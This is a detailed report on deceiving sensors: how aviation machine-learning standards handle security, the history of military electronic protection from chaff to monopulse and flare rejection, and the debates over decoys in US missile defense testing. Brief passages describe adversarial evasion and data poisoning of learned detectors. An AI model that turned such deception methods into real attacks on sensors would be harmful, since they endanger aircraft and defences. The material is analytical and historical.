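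| EASA concept paper, second issue | Mentioned: left to hardware analysis | Covered: assurance of the learning process | Covered: existing security guidance applies | Disputed: depends on the meaning of IUEI | Absent | Covered: evasion by small changes | Covered: poisoning by altered data |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned if specific to AI | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: threats specific to AI | Mentioned: threats specific to AI |
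| ETSI EN 304 223 | Absent | Mentioned: testing and secure design | Covered: protection of systems and data | Mentioned on a wide reading: unexpected inputs | Mentioned on a wide reading: unexpected inputs | Covered: must withstand adversarial attacks | Covered: protection of training data |
| prEN 18282, draft | Absent | Mentioned: model flaws | Mentioned: confidentiality attacks | Mentioned on a wide reading: designed inputs | Mentioned on a wide reading: designed inputs | Covered: adversarial examples | Covered: data and model poisoning |

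No document is rated simply "covered" for radiated false signals or misleading real objects. The newer documents do better on patterns designed to fool a learned detector and on corrupted training data, mostly because laboratory research on those attacks was available. A "covered" entry does not mean that a system will resist the attack. EASA, for example, covers evasion by asking applicants to assess the risk and check their own countermeasures, but it sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

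### Why the committees divided the work

The ED-324 committee wanted to cover machine learning without disturbing the existing standards. If ED-324 had its own security requirements, a manufacturer that already follows DO-326B would have to reconcile two sets for the same aircraft. Leaving security out also fits a cautious approach overall. The committee began with models that do not change in service, kept them out of the most critical functions, and left reinforcement learning for a later issue. Even so, the first issue has taken more than six years, and including security could have delayed it further.

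EASA similarly tried to stay as close as possible to the existing safety process. Attacks posed a further difficulty, because regulators can hardly require a particular defence when none has proved reliable. But DO-356A already calls for testers to try to defeat security measures, and a standard for learned systems could likewise require them to attack the detector and report how often they succeed.

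The industrial committees refer safety engineers to security standards for a similar reason. Safety engineers know how equipment fails and rely on security engineers to know how intruders work. Threats can also change faster than a safety standard can be revised. This division of work suits network intrusion, but it leaves nobody responsible for dealing with decoys.

EUROCAE has recognised part of the problem. Its group on complex aircraft systems is preparing a report, ER-048, on how safety and security affect each other during development. The security subgroup for ED-324 also planned to consult regulators, ISO, and SAE's committees on system safety and on security. These efforts may settle who should handle a forged message or a poisoned data set on an airliner.

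Civil committees will probably continue to give physical deception a lower priority, and they have some reason to. Someone could build a false runway to deceive a learned program that helps pilots find the runway, but few people would have the motive and means. The states monitored by missile warning detectors may have both, and military engineers have had to design sensors with such opponents in mind.

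## How have militaries designed sensors against deception?

Electronic protection, which older books call electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM), is the set of measures that keep a sensor working under jamming and deception. The Naval Air Warfare Center's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997) lists both names. Designers of electronic protection start from an opponent's equipment, whereas safety engineers start from a function and ask how it could fail. In *Electronic Counter-Countermeasures*, a chapter of the *Radar Handbook*, Farina advises designers to understand the opponent's techniques before choosing defences, and to begin by making the radar's own signals hard to intercept.

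*Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, describes three kinds of clue that can separate a real signal from a false one. The real signal may have a natural feature that the imitation lacks. The false signal may have an oddity, such as arriving from the wrong direction. The radar may put a code into its pulses and accept only echoes that carry it, as a coded machine guard responds only to its matching part. The code does not stop a repeater, which receives the radar's pulse and sends back a copy.

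### Chaff over Hamburg

Chaff consists of thin conducting strips cut to half the radar's wavelength, the length that reflects best. A cloud of them produces so many echoes that operators cannot pick out the aircraft. The British called it Window and the Germans called it Düppel. The German Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns, had a wavelength of 53.6 cm, so the strips had to be about 27 cm long.

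Britain and Germany both thought of Window early but held back for fear that the other would copy it, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. British air defence commanders agreed to its use only when they thought their newer radars could cope if Germany retaliated, according to *Chaff (countermeasure)*. The Royal Air Force dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. A press account reprinted in Heinl Radio News Service's *Heinl radio business letter* (1945) describes German surprise and exceptionally low bomber losses.

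Chaff surprised the German defences at Hamburg even though the air ministry had known of the danger for months. A wartime German timeline reproduced in *Düppel considerations* shows that the ministry called for immediate action against chaff in October 1942. In January 1943 a test centre at Werneuchen pointed to a promising remedy. Its engineers first demonstrated that remedy for the Würzburg radar on 10 August, just over two weeks after the Hamburg raid, so the gun crews had no protection ready during the raid.

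The remedy used speed. Chaff slows almost at once to the speed of the surrounding air, while the bomber flies on. An object approaching a radar raises the frequency of the echo, an effect named after Christian Doppler:

frequency shift = 2 × speed towards the radar / wavelength

A bomber flying straight towards a Würzburg radar at 100 metres per second shifts the frequency of its echo by about 373 cycles per second, while chaff drifting at 10 metres per second shifts it by only 37. One German filter accepted shifts between 200 and 700 cycles per second, or approach speeds of 54 to 188 metres per second, so it would have rejected the chaff. It would also have rejected a bomber flying at 100 metres per second on a course more than about 58 degrees away from the line to the radar, because too little of its speed was towards the antenna. By January 1945 only 40 to 50 of the 1,000 sets Germany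 had ordered were in use.

In September 1943 German engineers also demonstrated a device called Nürnberg, which let operators listen for the flicker that turning propellers, unlike chaff, add to an echo. For night fighters, Germany introduced the SN-2 radar, which could detect aircraft through Window, the British chaff, according to the History Learning Site. Its wavelength was several times longer than that of earlier radars, so the existing strips were the wrong length. In July 1944 a German crew landed an SN-2 aircraft at a British airfield by mistake, and the British soon had longer strips and jammers to match, so the radar's protection lasted less than a year in wide use.

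### From scanning trackers to monopulse

A tracking radar has to keep its antenna pointed at a moving target. Many early ones used conical scanning, in which the beam circles around the direction the antenna is pointing. If the target is off centre, its echo grows stronger and weaker once per circle, and the timing of the peak shows which way to turn.

The radar finds direction from changes in signal strength over time, so an aircraft can mislead it with an inverse-gain repeater, which amplifies the radar's signal most when it is weakest. The combined return then peaks on the wrong side of the circle, and the antenna turns away from the aircraft.

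Designers first tried to hide the radar's scan by moving only the receiving beam in a circle, so that the aircraft received a steady signal with no pattern to invert. Masters describes how a jammer can counter this by varying its signal at a rate that sweeps through the likely scanning rates, which disrupts the radar whenever the two rates match.

Monopulse radar receives each echo in two or more beams at once and compares them, so it does not have to compare echoes received at different times. For example, if the left beam receives a strength of 0.6 and the right beam 0.4, the target appears to be left of centre.

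direction signal = (left − right) / (left + right) = 0.2

A monopulse radar finds a target's direction by comparing the strength of a single returning wave in two beams, dividing the difference by the sum. If the beams receive 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.2. If a repeater on the aircraft doubles the strength, the beams receive 1.2 and 0.8, and the result is still 0.2. A transmitter on the aircraft therefore cannot alter the measured direction by changing its power. A jammer can even help the radar by acting as a beacon.

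Two transmitters at separate points can still distort the arriving wave enough to produce a false direction. Masters describes this technique, called cross-eye, as effective in one chapter and only marginally effective in another. Monopulse also does not protect the measurement of distance. A repeater can lay a strong copy over the true echo and then gradually delay it, so that the tracker follows the copy away from the aircraft. Designers responded by tracking the front edge of the echo, which arrives before any delayed copy. Opponents then used the timing of earlier pulses to send a "cover" pulse that begins before the true echo.

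### Signals from outside the main beam

Every radar antenna has sidelobes, directions outside the main beam in which it still transmits and receives weakly. A strong transmitter can send noise or false echoes through them. The radar then displays the false echoes in the direction of its main beam, where there may be nothing.

A radar can use a second, less directional "guard" antenna to reject false pulses that enter through the main antenna's sidelobes. Suppose the main antenna amplifies signals 10,000 times in its beam and ten times in its sidelobes, while the guard antenna amplifies them 50 times from every direction. An echo in the main beam is then 200 times stronger in the main antenna than in the guard antenna, while a false pulse through a sidelobe is five times stronger in the guard antenna. The receiver compares the signals from the two antennas and discards any that are stronger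 in the guard antenna, a method called sidelobe blanking.

Blanking also discards any real echo that arrives at the same moment as the jamming, so it would discard everything if the noise were continuous. For continuous noise, engineers use cancelling, which subtracts the noise from the main signal. In this example, the main antenna receives the jammer a fifth as strongly as the guard antenna does, so the receiver subtracts a fifth of the guard signal. In practice, it also has to match the timing of the two waves. A second jammer in another direction needs a different fraction, and so another antenna. In general, an array of *n* small antennas can suppress at most *n* − 1 jammers in separate directions.

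Neither blanking nor cancelling works against a transmitter inside the main beam, because its signal arrives from the same direction as the echo. A narrower beam makes it harder for an opponent to place a transmitter there.

### Flares and heat-seeking missiles

Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards the strongest source of infrared light, usually the hot metal of a jet exhaust. Aircraft could deceive them by dropping a burning flare, which was a stronger source. To distinguish aircraft from flares, designers looked for differences in colour, movement and shape.

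Hotter objects emit a larger share of their energy at short wavelengths. By the standard formula for heat radiation, a flare at 2,000 kelvin (about 1,700 °C) is 4.5 times as bright at a wavelength of 2 micrometres as at 4 micrometres, while metal at 800 kelvin is about a third as bright at 2 micrometres as at 4. The ratio is 13 times higher for the flare, so a seeker that measures both wavelengths with two detectors can ignore the flare even though it is brighter. Some seekers also reject a source that slows down quickly or lights up abruptly, as flares do.

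Manufacturers responded with flares that burn at colours closer to an engine's and flares that keep moving forward. Later seekers form an image and compare its shape with an aircraft's. Decoy makers now have to imitate several features at once, although each feature can be imitated on its own.

The differences behind these replies carry over unevenly to missile warning:

| False signal | Difference that the reply used | Value in missile warning |
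|---|---|---|
| Chaff | Air slows it down | None in space, where a light object keeps pace with a heavy one |
| Repeater that reverses changes in strength | Direction of a single arriving wave | Gives the true direction of the source, but not whether it is a missile |
| Signal through the sidelobes | Strength in the main antenna and a guard antenna | Rejects a transmitter outside the main beam |
| Flare | Colour, movement and shape | Colour and movement help against a fire on the ground, but a missile seen from orbit has no visible shape |

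None of them separates an attacking missile from an unarmed rocket of the same type.

### Putting a number on protection

The oldest measure of resistance to noise jamming is the burn-through range, the distance inside which a radar can detect its target despite the jamming. Suppose the target carries the jammer. The radar's pulse spreads out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jamming makes only one trip and weakens with the square. USAFA ECE's *Jammer / J/S Explorer*, a teaching page from the US Air Force Academy, gives the ratio of jamming to echo as:

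*J*/*S* = 4π × *P*j × *G*j × *R*² / (*P*t × *G*t × σ)

*P*j and *P*t are the powers of the jammer and the radar, and *G*j and *G*t measure how strongly their antennas concentrate that power. *R* is the distance, and σ is the target's radar cross-section, which measures how well the target reflects radar waves.

If a one-megawatt radar with an antenna gain of 10,000 illuminates an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 square metres, and the aircraft carries a 100-watt jammer with a gain of 10, the jamming and the echo are equally strong at 2.8 km. The Navy's engineers call this distance the crossover range. *Burn-Through / Crossover Range* explains that they use "burn-through" for the distance at which the jamming is only just effective. In their example, the jamming must be four times as strong as the echo for this. With that ratio, the burn-through range here is 5.6 km, because the ratio of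 jamming to echo quadruples when the distance doubles.

The ECCM improvement factor, which the American radar engineer S. L. Johnston introduced in the 1970s, measures how much a protective device helps. ElAyadi and Ibrahim (1999), in *A Global Approach to Objective Evaluation and Comparison of Potential Performances*, define it as a ratio in decibels:

improvement factor = 10 × log₁₀ (jamming power needed with the device / power needed without it)

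A factor of 20 decibels means that the opponent needs 100 times the power for the same effect. In the example, it would extend the burn-through range tenfold, to 56 km. If the jammer stayed at a fixed distance while another aircraft approached, only the echo would change with the aircraft's range, and the same factor would extend the burn-through range about 3.2 times. Johnston (1995) points out in *Comments on "An approximate improvement factor expression in terms of interference spectrum"* that the measure entered the standard American definitions of radar terms.

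Johnston himself had reservations about the older measure, burn-through range. A radar anthology listed by TextbookRush includes his 1974 article "Burnthrough Range, An Overrated Parameter". Burn-through depends on relative power, and deception needs much less power than noise jamming. A copy of the Navy handbook on RF Cafe's *jamming to signal ratio constant power* page warns that a jammer's effectiveness is not a direct function of the jamming-to-signal ratio. Once a technique has enough power, adding more rarely helps, and too much may cause a modern radar to ignore the signal or switch to a protected mode.

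The improvement factor also measures only one device against one technique. ElAyadi and Ibrahim object that it cannot rate a whole radar, whose resistance also depends on its power, its antenna and choices throughout the design. Some of these choices involve trade-offs. According to their formulas, for example, stretching each pulse over a longer time makes a radar harder to intercept but easier to deceive with a repeater.

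One rating for a radar that changes frequency shows how an average can mislead. It averages the radar's protection against three opponents, treated as equally probable. The first spreads noise over every frequency, the second measures each new frequency and follows it, and the third records the pattern of changes and predicts it. Suppose the radar uses 20 frequencies, the follower needs half the time between changes to catch up, and the recorder needs a tenth of the mission to learn the pattern. Leaving out a multiplier common to all three, the protection is 20 against the first, 10.5 against the second and 2.9 against the third, with an average of 11.1. An opponent with a suitable recorder would choose the third method, leaving the radar with about a quarter of the average protection.

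### Ukraine, threat libraries and learned methods

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly measured performance can change. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, the rate was 6%. These figures don't come from a published trial, but Ukrainian users also reported a steep fall.

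Russia has protected its drones and glide bombs with arrays of small antennas that suppress signals coming from a jammer's direction. An array of *n* antennas can suppress at most *n* − 1 separate jammers. Russia's arrays have grown from four antennas to eight and then sixteen, so the number of jammers needed to overwhelm one has risen from four to sixteen. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have also flown drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which leaves no radio link to jam.

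Ukraine and Russia both use decoys. Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones, some with reflectors that enlarge their radar echo, alongside its attack drones. Masters calls this tactic threat saturation. It works even if the radar measures every drone correctly, because the defender has too many objects to examine or shoot at. Filtering out false signals therefore isn't enough, and defenders have had to find cheaper ways to shoot down drones that may be harmless.

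Military aircraft identify radars using a threat library, a stored list of known transmitters with their frequencies, pulse lengths and pulse timing. A warning receiver compares each signal it picks up with this list. Armed forces update these libraries while they are in use. The Naval Air Warfare Center's list of abbreviations includes entries for an Air Force reprogramming database, a Navy reprogrammable library and a reprogramming facility.

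In early 2022, American F-35 fighters patrolling near Ukraine detected a Russian-made air defence radar that intelligence officers could identify but the aircraft could not. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing flew the patrols, later suggested that the radar was using a mode held in reserve for war. The aircraft recorded the signal, which gave engineers the data they needed to update the library. The library had no fault as IEC 61508 defines the term, since it matched everything known to the people who compiled it, but it still needed the update.

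Engineers have turned to machine learning to handle signals that are not in existing libraries. In the early 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began programmes to develop software that could analyse an unfamiliar radar or radio link during a mission and choose a response. Defence companies were promoting similar products in 2025, but published error rates are hard to find, especially for use against an opponent who has studied the software.

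The clearest recent use of a learned detector as electronic protection is on small drones in Ukraine. When jamming cuts the link to the pilot, the detector uses camera images to steer the drone over the last few hundred metres. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a contract to supply 33,000 such guidance kits. Radio noise does not affect a camera, but relying on the detector exposes the drone to decoys and misleading patterns, which have fooled similar detectors in laboratory studies.

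### Requirements, evidence and secrecy

In civil aviation, the severity of a failure determines how rigorous the work must be. The designers of a protected radar also need to know what equipment the opponent has, so their requirement depends on intelligence and can contain errors that they could not find by analysing their own equipment. According to a publication from DRDO, India's defence research organisation, poor electronic intelligence left the Israeli Air Force badly prepared for Arab air defences before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Israel lost many aircraft in the first few days before it adapted its countermeasures.

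Evidence that a sensor resists deception can become outdated even when the equipment and its use stay the same, whereas safety evidence usually remains valid. In 1981 Masters listed coherent processing, in which the radar checks that the wave pattern continues exactly from pulse to pulse, as a protection against deception because jammers had difficulty matching the pattern. By the end of the century, the Naval Air Warfare Center's list of abbreviations included the digital radio-frequency memory, which stores a radar's pulse and replays an accurate copy. Radars that relied on coherent processing for protection had lost much of it, even though their parts still worked.

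For this reason Masters values human operators highly. An automatic system tracks a target more accurately than a person when there is no jamming, but under jamming a skilled operator often does better and can recognise a trick the designers never considered. Missile warning operators have less time to use that skill.

Safety engineering and military sensor design differ most in secrecy. Aviation authorities publish accident reports so that every manufacturer can correct the same mistake. Masters left current equipment out of his textbook and referred students to a separate classified volume, because an opponent who knows how a filter works can design a signal to pass it. This secrecy also means that fewer people can check the filter.

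## What have missile defense tests shown about decoys?

Militaries usually keep secret how well their sensors resist deception. American missile defence is a partial exception, because Congress, its auditors and outside scientists have argued about the tests in public since the 1990s. The main system in dispute is Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which the Pentagon built to protect the United States from a small number of intercontinental missiles. It fires a rocket, called an interceptor, which releases a kill vehicle in space. This small craft uses an infrared sensor to steer into the warhead and destroy it by collision. An attacker can release decoys alongside the warhead, so the kill vehicle has to distinguish the warhead from the decoys.

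### Why light decoys work in space

After a missile's engines stop, its warhead, its empty final stage and anything else it has released coast through space together. For a missile fired from North Korea at the continental United States, this coasting lasts about 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Gravity accelerates all these objects equally, whatever their mass, so a balloon keeps pace with a warhead.

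Air would separate them, because the rate at which it slows an object depends on the object's mass:

slowing = ½ × air density × speed² × *C* × *A* / *m*

*A* is the area facing the airflow, *m* is the mass, and *C* depends on the shape. Ignoring the difference in shape, a 1 kg balloon 2.2 metres across would slow about 4,300 times as fast as a 500 kg warhead 0.75 metres across at its base. But the air above about 100 km is too thin for this difference to help much, and a warhead falls from that height to its target in less than a minute.

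Until then, sensors must rely on how the objects look and move. A thin balloon usually warms and cools faster than a heavy warhead, so their temperatures may differ. A spinning object gives a steady signal, while a tumbling one flickers. Radar also measures the strength of each object's echo and how it varies. The attacker controls all of these cues. The American Physical Society notes that an attacker could build decoys that resemble the warhead, make every object look different, or disguise the warhead as a decoy.

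A kill vehicle can make little use of shape to tell a warhead from decoys. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that each object appears as a point of light until one or two seconds before impact. A kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at four times the force of gravity would move only about 20 metres in the last second, while the objects may be hundreds of metres apart.

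### A different question from missile warning

Missile defense engineers use "discrimination" to mean finding the warhead among other objects, while Strategic Command uses it to mean deciding whether an event threatens the United States. Infrared satellites usually detect a launch before the missile releases any decoys, and a balloon decoy cannot imitate a launch. The difficulty of finding a warhead in space is therefore weak evidence that an opponent could fake or hide a launch.

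Missile defense and missile warning overlap once a missile's engines stop, because the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system uses the same large radars that provide missile warning. A radar crew that counted every decoy balloon as a warhead would overstate the size of a real attack, which might affect the president's response.

### Eight decoys in 1997 and 1998

The programme began with two flights in which a sensor observed a group of objects without trying to hit any of them. Boeing's sensor flew in June 1997 and Raytheon's in January 1998, in competition for the kill vehicle contract. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) lists the same nine target objects for both flights:

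| Object | Number |
|---|---|
| Mock warhead | 1 |
| Medium rigid replica of the warhead, much lighter | 2 |
| Small light replica, released from a canister | 1 |
| Small balloon, released from a canister | 2 |
| Medium balloon | 2 |
| Large balloon | 1 |

The rocket stage that released the objects could also appear in the sensor's view. Wright writes that the kill vehicle could not distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead. Boeing and its subcontractor TRW reported that Boeing's sensor could tell them apart.

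TRW's software measured features of each object's infrared signal and compared them with reference data, stored predictions of how each object should look at that point in the flight. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW ran the software on the ground after the 1997 flight and reported that it had ranked the mock warhead first.

### The dispute over TRW's software

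Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired in March 1996, was already suing the company. She alleged that it had misled the government about what an earlier addition to the software could do, and later added claims about the flight test. In May 2000 Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote to the White House. He alleged that the companies had tampered with the data, that the sensor could not tell the warhead from the decoys, and that officials had reduced the number of decoys in later tests to hide this.

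GAO found that the test had gone much worse than the word "excellent" in the contractors' report suggested. The sensor did not cool to its intended temperature, its power supply produced electrical noise that looked like objects, and its false alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. A Boeing engineer had tracked the real objects by hand, which kept the false alarms from overwhelming TRW's software.

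TRW also based its reported success on about a third of the signals the sensor collected. The company left out the early part of the flight, when the sensor's temperature was changing, and some of the last seconds. When it later analysed a few more of those seconds, one decoy rose in the ranking, though the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine whether the warhead would have stayed first in the seconds TRW still left out. The contractors disclosed this selection of data in writing in April 1998, about eight months after first reporting success. Project officials said they had known about it since August 1997 from conversations, but neither they nor the contractors could produce a record of the conversations.

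The Pentagon had asked a group of scientists from federally funded laboratories, the Phase One Engineering Team, to examine the software. In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and that its members' tests gave essentially the same results as TRW's. But the team started from signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, and used 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations to build its reference data. Because of this, GAO, which did not rerun the analysis itself, concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

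The team also called the software "fragile", because it was unlikely to work if the objects did not closely match the reference data. The team predicted success in the first planned intercept test if the target objects, which Boeing's sensor had already observed, deployed as expected. An enemy would be unlikely to let the defence observe its objects before an attack.

The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO had found no fraud, and that the Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen Raytheon's design instead. That reply is fair about TRW's program, but it does not answer the team's warning about stored predictions, because Raytheon's kill vehicle also compared its sensor data with stored information.

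### From eight decoys to one

The programme had planned to use the same nine objects in its first two intercept tests, but it used only the mock warhead and the large balloon. It left out all three replicas of the warhead.

According to GAO, the programme manager was responding to a panel led by Larry Welch, which had found that American programmes could not yet reliably hit even a simple target in space. The panel wanted to solve that problem before adding decoys. Officials and contractors disagreed about how many objects to keep. Raytheon wanted to keep all nine, partly because a change would mean revising its software. Boeing and TRW proposed the warhead and three balloons, because using more objects made it more likely that one would deploy wrongly.

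This account explains the change without relying on Postol's claim that officials wanted to hide a weakness. The *Assessment* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised missile defence, accepted that such limits might be appropriate early in a programme. It objected to supporters using the results to argue that the system was ready to deploy.

### The intercept tests

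Wright's paper and a table in Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021) describe the tests. The table below gives brightness as the kill vehicle's infrared sensor would have measured it.

| Date | Test | Objects with the mock warhead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | IFT-3 | One large balloon, about six times as bright as the warhead | Hit |
| 2000 | IFT-4, IFT-5 | Same type of balloon, which did not inflate properly in IFT-5 | Two misses: the sensor's cooling failed, then the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket |
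| 2001 | IFT-6, IFT-7 | One balloon, probably more than three times as bright, and the final rocket stage | Two hits |
| March and October 2002 | IFT-8, IFT-9 | One large balloon and the rocket stage, both brighter, and two small balloons, both dimmer | Two hits |
| 2002 to 2005 | IFT-10, IFT-13C, IFT-14 | Never observed | Three failures early in the test |
| 2006, 2007 | FTG-02, FTG-03A | No balloons | A glancing blow, then a hit |
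| 2008 | FTG-05 | Balloons planned, but they did not deploy | Hit |
| 2010, 2013 | FTG-06, FTG-06A, FTG-07 | Decoys planned | Three failures |
| 2014 | FTG-06B | Apparently two decoys and the rocket stage | Hit |
| 2017 | FTG-15 | Apparently one decoy, much dimmer, and a brighter rocket stage | Hit |

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in 20 tests. Those successes include tests in 2019 and 2023, for which there is little public information about decoys. The society does not count a 2006 test in which the interceptor hit its target with a glancing blow, but the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for the system, considers that test a success.

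The details became harder to establish after May 2002, when the agency announced that it would classify information about test targets, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016). For the 2014 and 2017 tests, Wright had to work mainly from published video. He also cites a report on the 2014 test in which the agency rated the discrimination task as near the minimum difficulty.

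Before each test with decoys, the kill vehicle received information about the objects it would encounter. In the 1999 test it detected the balloon first and identified it from stored data on its appearance, without needing to compare it with the warhead. When the balloon failed to inflate properly in July 2000, the programme's director, Ronald Kadish, said on camera that this presented "a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The test could not show how serious the problem was, because the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket.

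The March 2002 test had three balloons instead of one. Boese's *Next U.S. Missile Defense Test To Have Three Decoys* reports that the Pentagon planned it to be more challenging. David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund (2002) replied that the extra balloons made the test more complex but did not make discrimination harder, since none looked like the warhead. The two small balloons were between a third and a half as bright as the warhead.

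Other test arrangements also helped the kill vehicle. In 2001 the target rocket appears to have released its objects almost in line with the approaching kill vehicle, so all of them stayed in view until late in the flight. If they had been spread out sideways, they would not all have fitted into its view during the last 70 seconds. In the 2017 test the warhead spun steadily, which kept its brightness constant. Early plans called for a tumbling warhead in 2001 or 2002, but Wright found that none had flown by 2018. The American Physical Society reports that in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background.

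### What a discrimination rate measures

In seven of these tests the kill vehicle faced at least one decoy and hit the warhead. Wright attributes the misses to faults in interceptors and kill vehicles and reports no case in which a kill vehicle pursued a balloon instead of the warhead. The public discrimination rate is therefore seven out of seven, but a true rate of 65% would still produce seven successes in seven trials about one time in 20. Even a hundred more successes against similar balloons would be weak evidence that a kill vehicle could tell the warhead from a decoy that looked like it.

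A simple model shows why. Let the warhead's brightness be 1 and the balloon's be *b*, and suppose that the sensor's measurements have a random error with standard deviation σ. The software knows both values and draws the line halfway between them. The chance of mistaking either object for the other is then:

chance of error = Φ(−(*b* − 1) / 2σ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations from its mean. With σ = 0.5, the same sensor and software give very different results:

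| Balloon's brightness | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| 6 | About 3 in 10 million |
| 3 | 2.3% |
| 1.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 50% |

Longer observation helps if the objects differ at all. Averaging 100 independent measurements cuts σ to 0.05, which reduces the error rate from 42% to 2.3%. If the objects match perfectly, the software still does no better than chance, however many measurements it averages.

Wrong reference data can make the software perform worse than guessing. Suppose it is set to expect a warhead of brightness 1 and a balloon of brightness 3, but the enemy's warhead has brightness 3 and the balloon 1. With the dividing line still at 2 and σ = 0.5, the software misidentifies each object 97.7% of the time, and averaging more measurements raises that error rate. This is an extreme form of the fragility the Phase One team described.

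Firing more interceptors does not necessarily overcome decoys. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of success, the success rate in tests so far, four fired at one warhead would have about a 96% chance of at least one hit. But if they all carry the same wrong prediction, they may all steer towards the same balloon, which IEC 61508 calls a common-cause failure. The United States has 44 interceptors, and the American Physical Society expects the system to fire four or five at each object it cannot rule out. At four each, one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys would use all 44.

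Tests of a warning detector against deception have the same limit. If engineers find that a false infrared plume fools the detector one time in 50, they have measured *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, only for that plume. An opponent who can change the plume's brightness or timing can change *s*.

### Could an enemy build convincing decoys?

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT, argued that an attacker able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the planned defence with fairly simple countermeasures. Critics objected that the study set no limit on the attacker's technical skill. A 1999 intelligence estimate, which the American Physical Society cites, supports the study on this point. It judged that new missile states would probably have developed countermeasures such as simple balloon decoys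 by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles, and that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology.

The test record partly supports the critics. A balloon inflated only partly in the 1997 flight, another failed to inflate properly in 2000, and the 2008 balloons did not deploy. If American engineers had this much trouble, North Korea could not count on its decoys working the first time. But a decoy that deploys badly may still confuse software designed to recognise a particular appearance, as Kadish recognised. An attacker doesn't need a perfect copy if the defence cannot reliably predict what the warhead will look like.

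Official reviewers have also treated decoys as a serious problem. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the importance of reliable discrimination "cannot be overemphasized". A year later the National Research Council, in a review Congress had ordered, concluded that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination". It considered the existing design inadequate even against limited threats, but it did not consider the task hopeless, and it proposed new interceptors and a chain of X-band radars. The radars would watch the objects for long periods alongside infrared sensors and share data with the kill vehicle in flight. The defence would also check the result of one shot before firing another.

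The model above supports part of this proposal, because taking more measurements, and more kinds of measurement, can expose an imperfect decoy but not a perfect one.

The Pentagon instead improved the existing system step by step. The American Physical Society concluded in a 2025 study that the system could not be expected within 15 years to protect reliably against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The study considered only North Korean missiles and excluded multiple or manoeuvring warheads. It is not entirely independent of *Countermeasures*, since Steve Fetter worked on both and Laura Grego, one of the study's leaders, is affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists. But its account of the test conditions relies heavily on Pentagon reports.

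Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the American Physical Society's study. The agency has also said, more broadly, that it conducts tests because successful ones reduce the value of missiles to potential adversaries. The society sees this as a disincentive to attempt harder tests, which are more likely to fail in public and cost $200 million to $300 million each.

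The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), uses more favourable wording. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), states that the system has demonstrated that it can defend the United States from a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures" when the full set of sensors is available. The previous year's rating was almost identical.

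DOT&E and the American Physical Society disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The physicists accept that the system may provide some capability against a few missiles with simple countermeasures. DOT&E and the agency define complex countermeasures as target dynamics, such as tumbling, and penetration aids (devices that help a warhead get past a defence). As of 2021, no GMD flight test had included complex countermeasures. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a real attacker would use simple or complex countermeasures, which intercept tests cannot settle.

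DOT&E also warns that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency develops test targets and detailed threat models. It recommends "parametric" targets, whose features engineers can vary systematically. Tests could then show how performance falls as a decoy becomes more like a warhead, instead of measuring performance against a single balloon decoy. Computer simulation could cover more cases, but it depends on accurate models of the threat. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, February 2025) reported the office's concern that modelling had not kept pace with countermeasures and electronic warfare.

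### A new radar and Golden Dome

The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Clear, Alaska, is the main recent addition to US defenses for telling warheads from decoys. It can watch several missiles for long periods, which the older sea-based X-band radar cannot do because of its narrow field of view. But it works in the S band, at wavelengths roughly three times as long, so its angular resolution is about a third as fine as that of an X-band radar with the same size antenna. It also measures distance less precisely.

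In June 2025 the radar acquired and tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and sent its data to the GMD system, which simulated an intercept. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test. Its public account does not state whether the radar distinguished the warhead from other objects, so the test is evidence only that the radar can track a target. The Missile Defense Agency completed the radar's development and initial operational testing in the 2025 financial year, and the Space Force expected to accept it early in the 2026 financial year. A satellite sensor intended to track and distinguish objects in all phases of flight is still in development.

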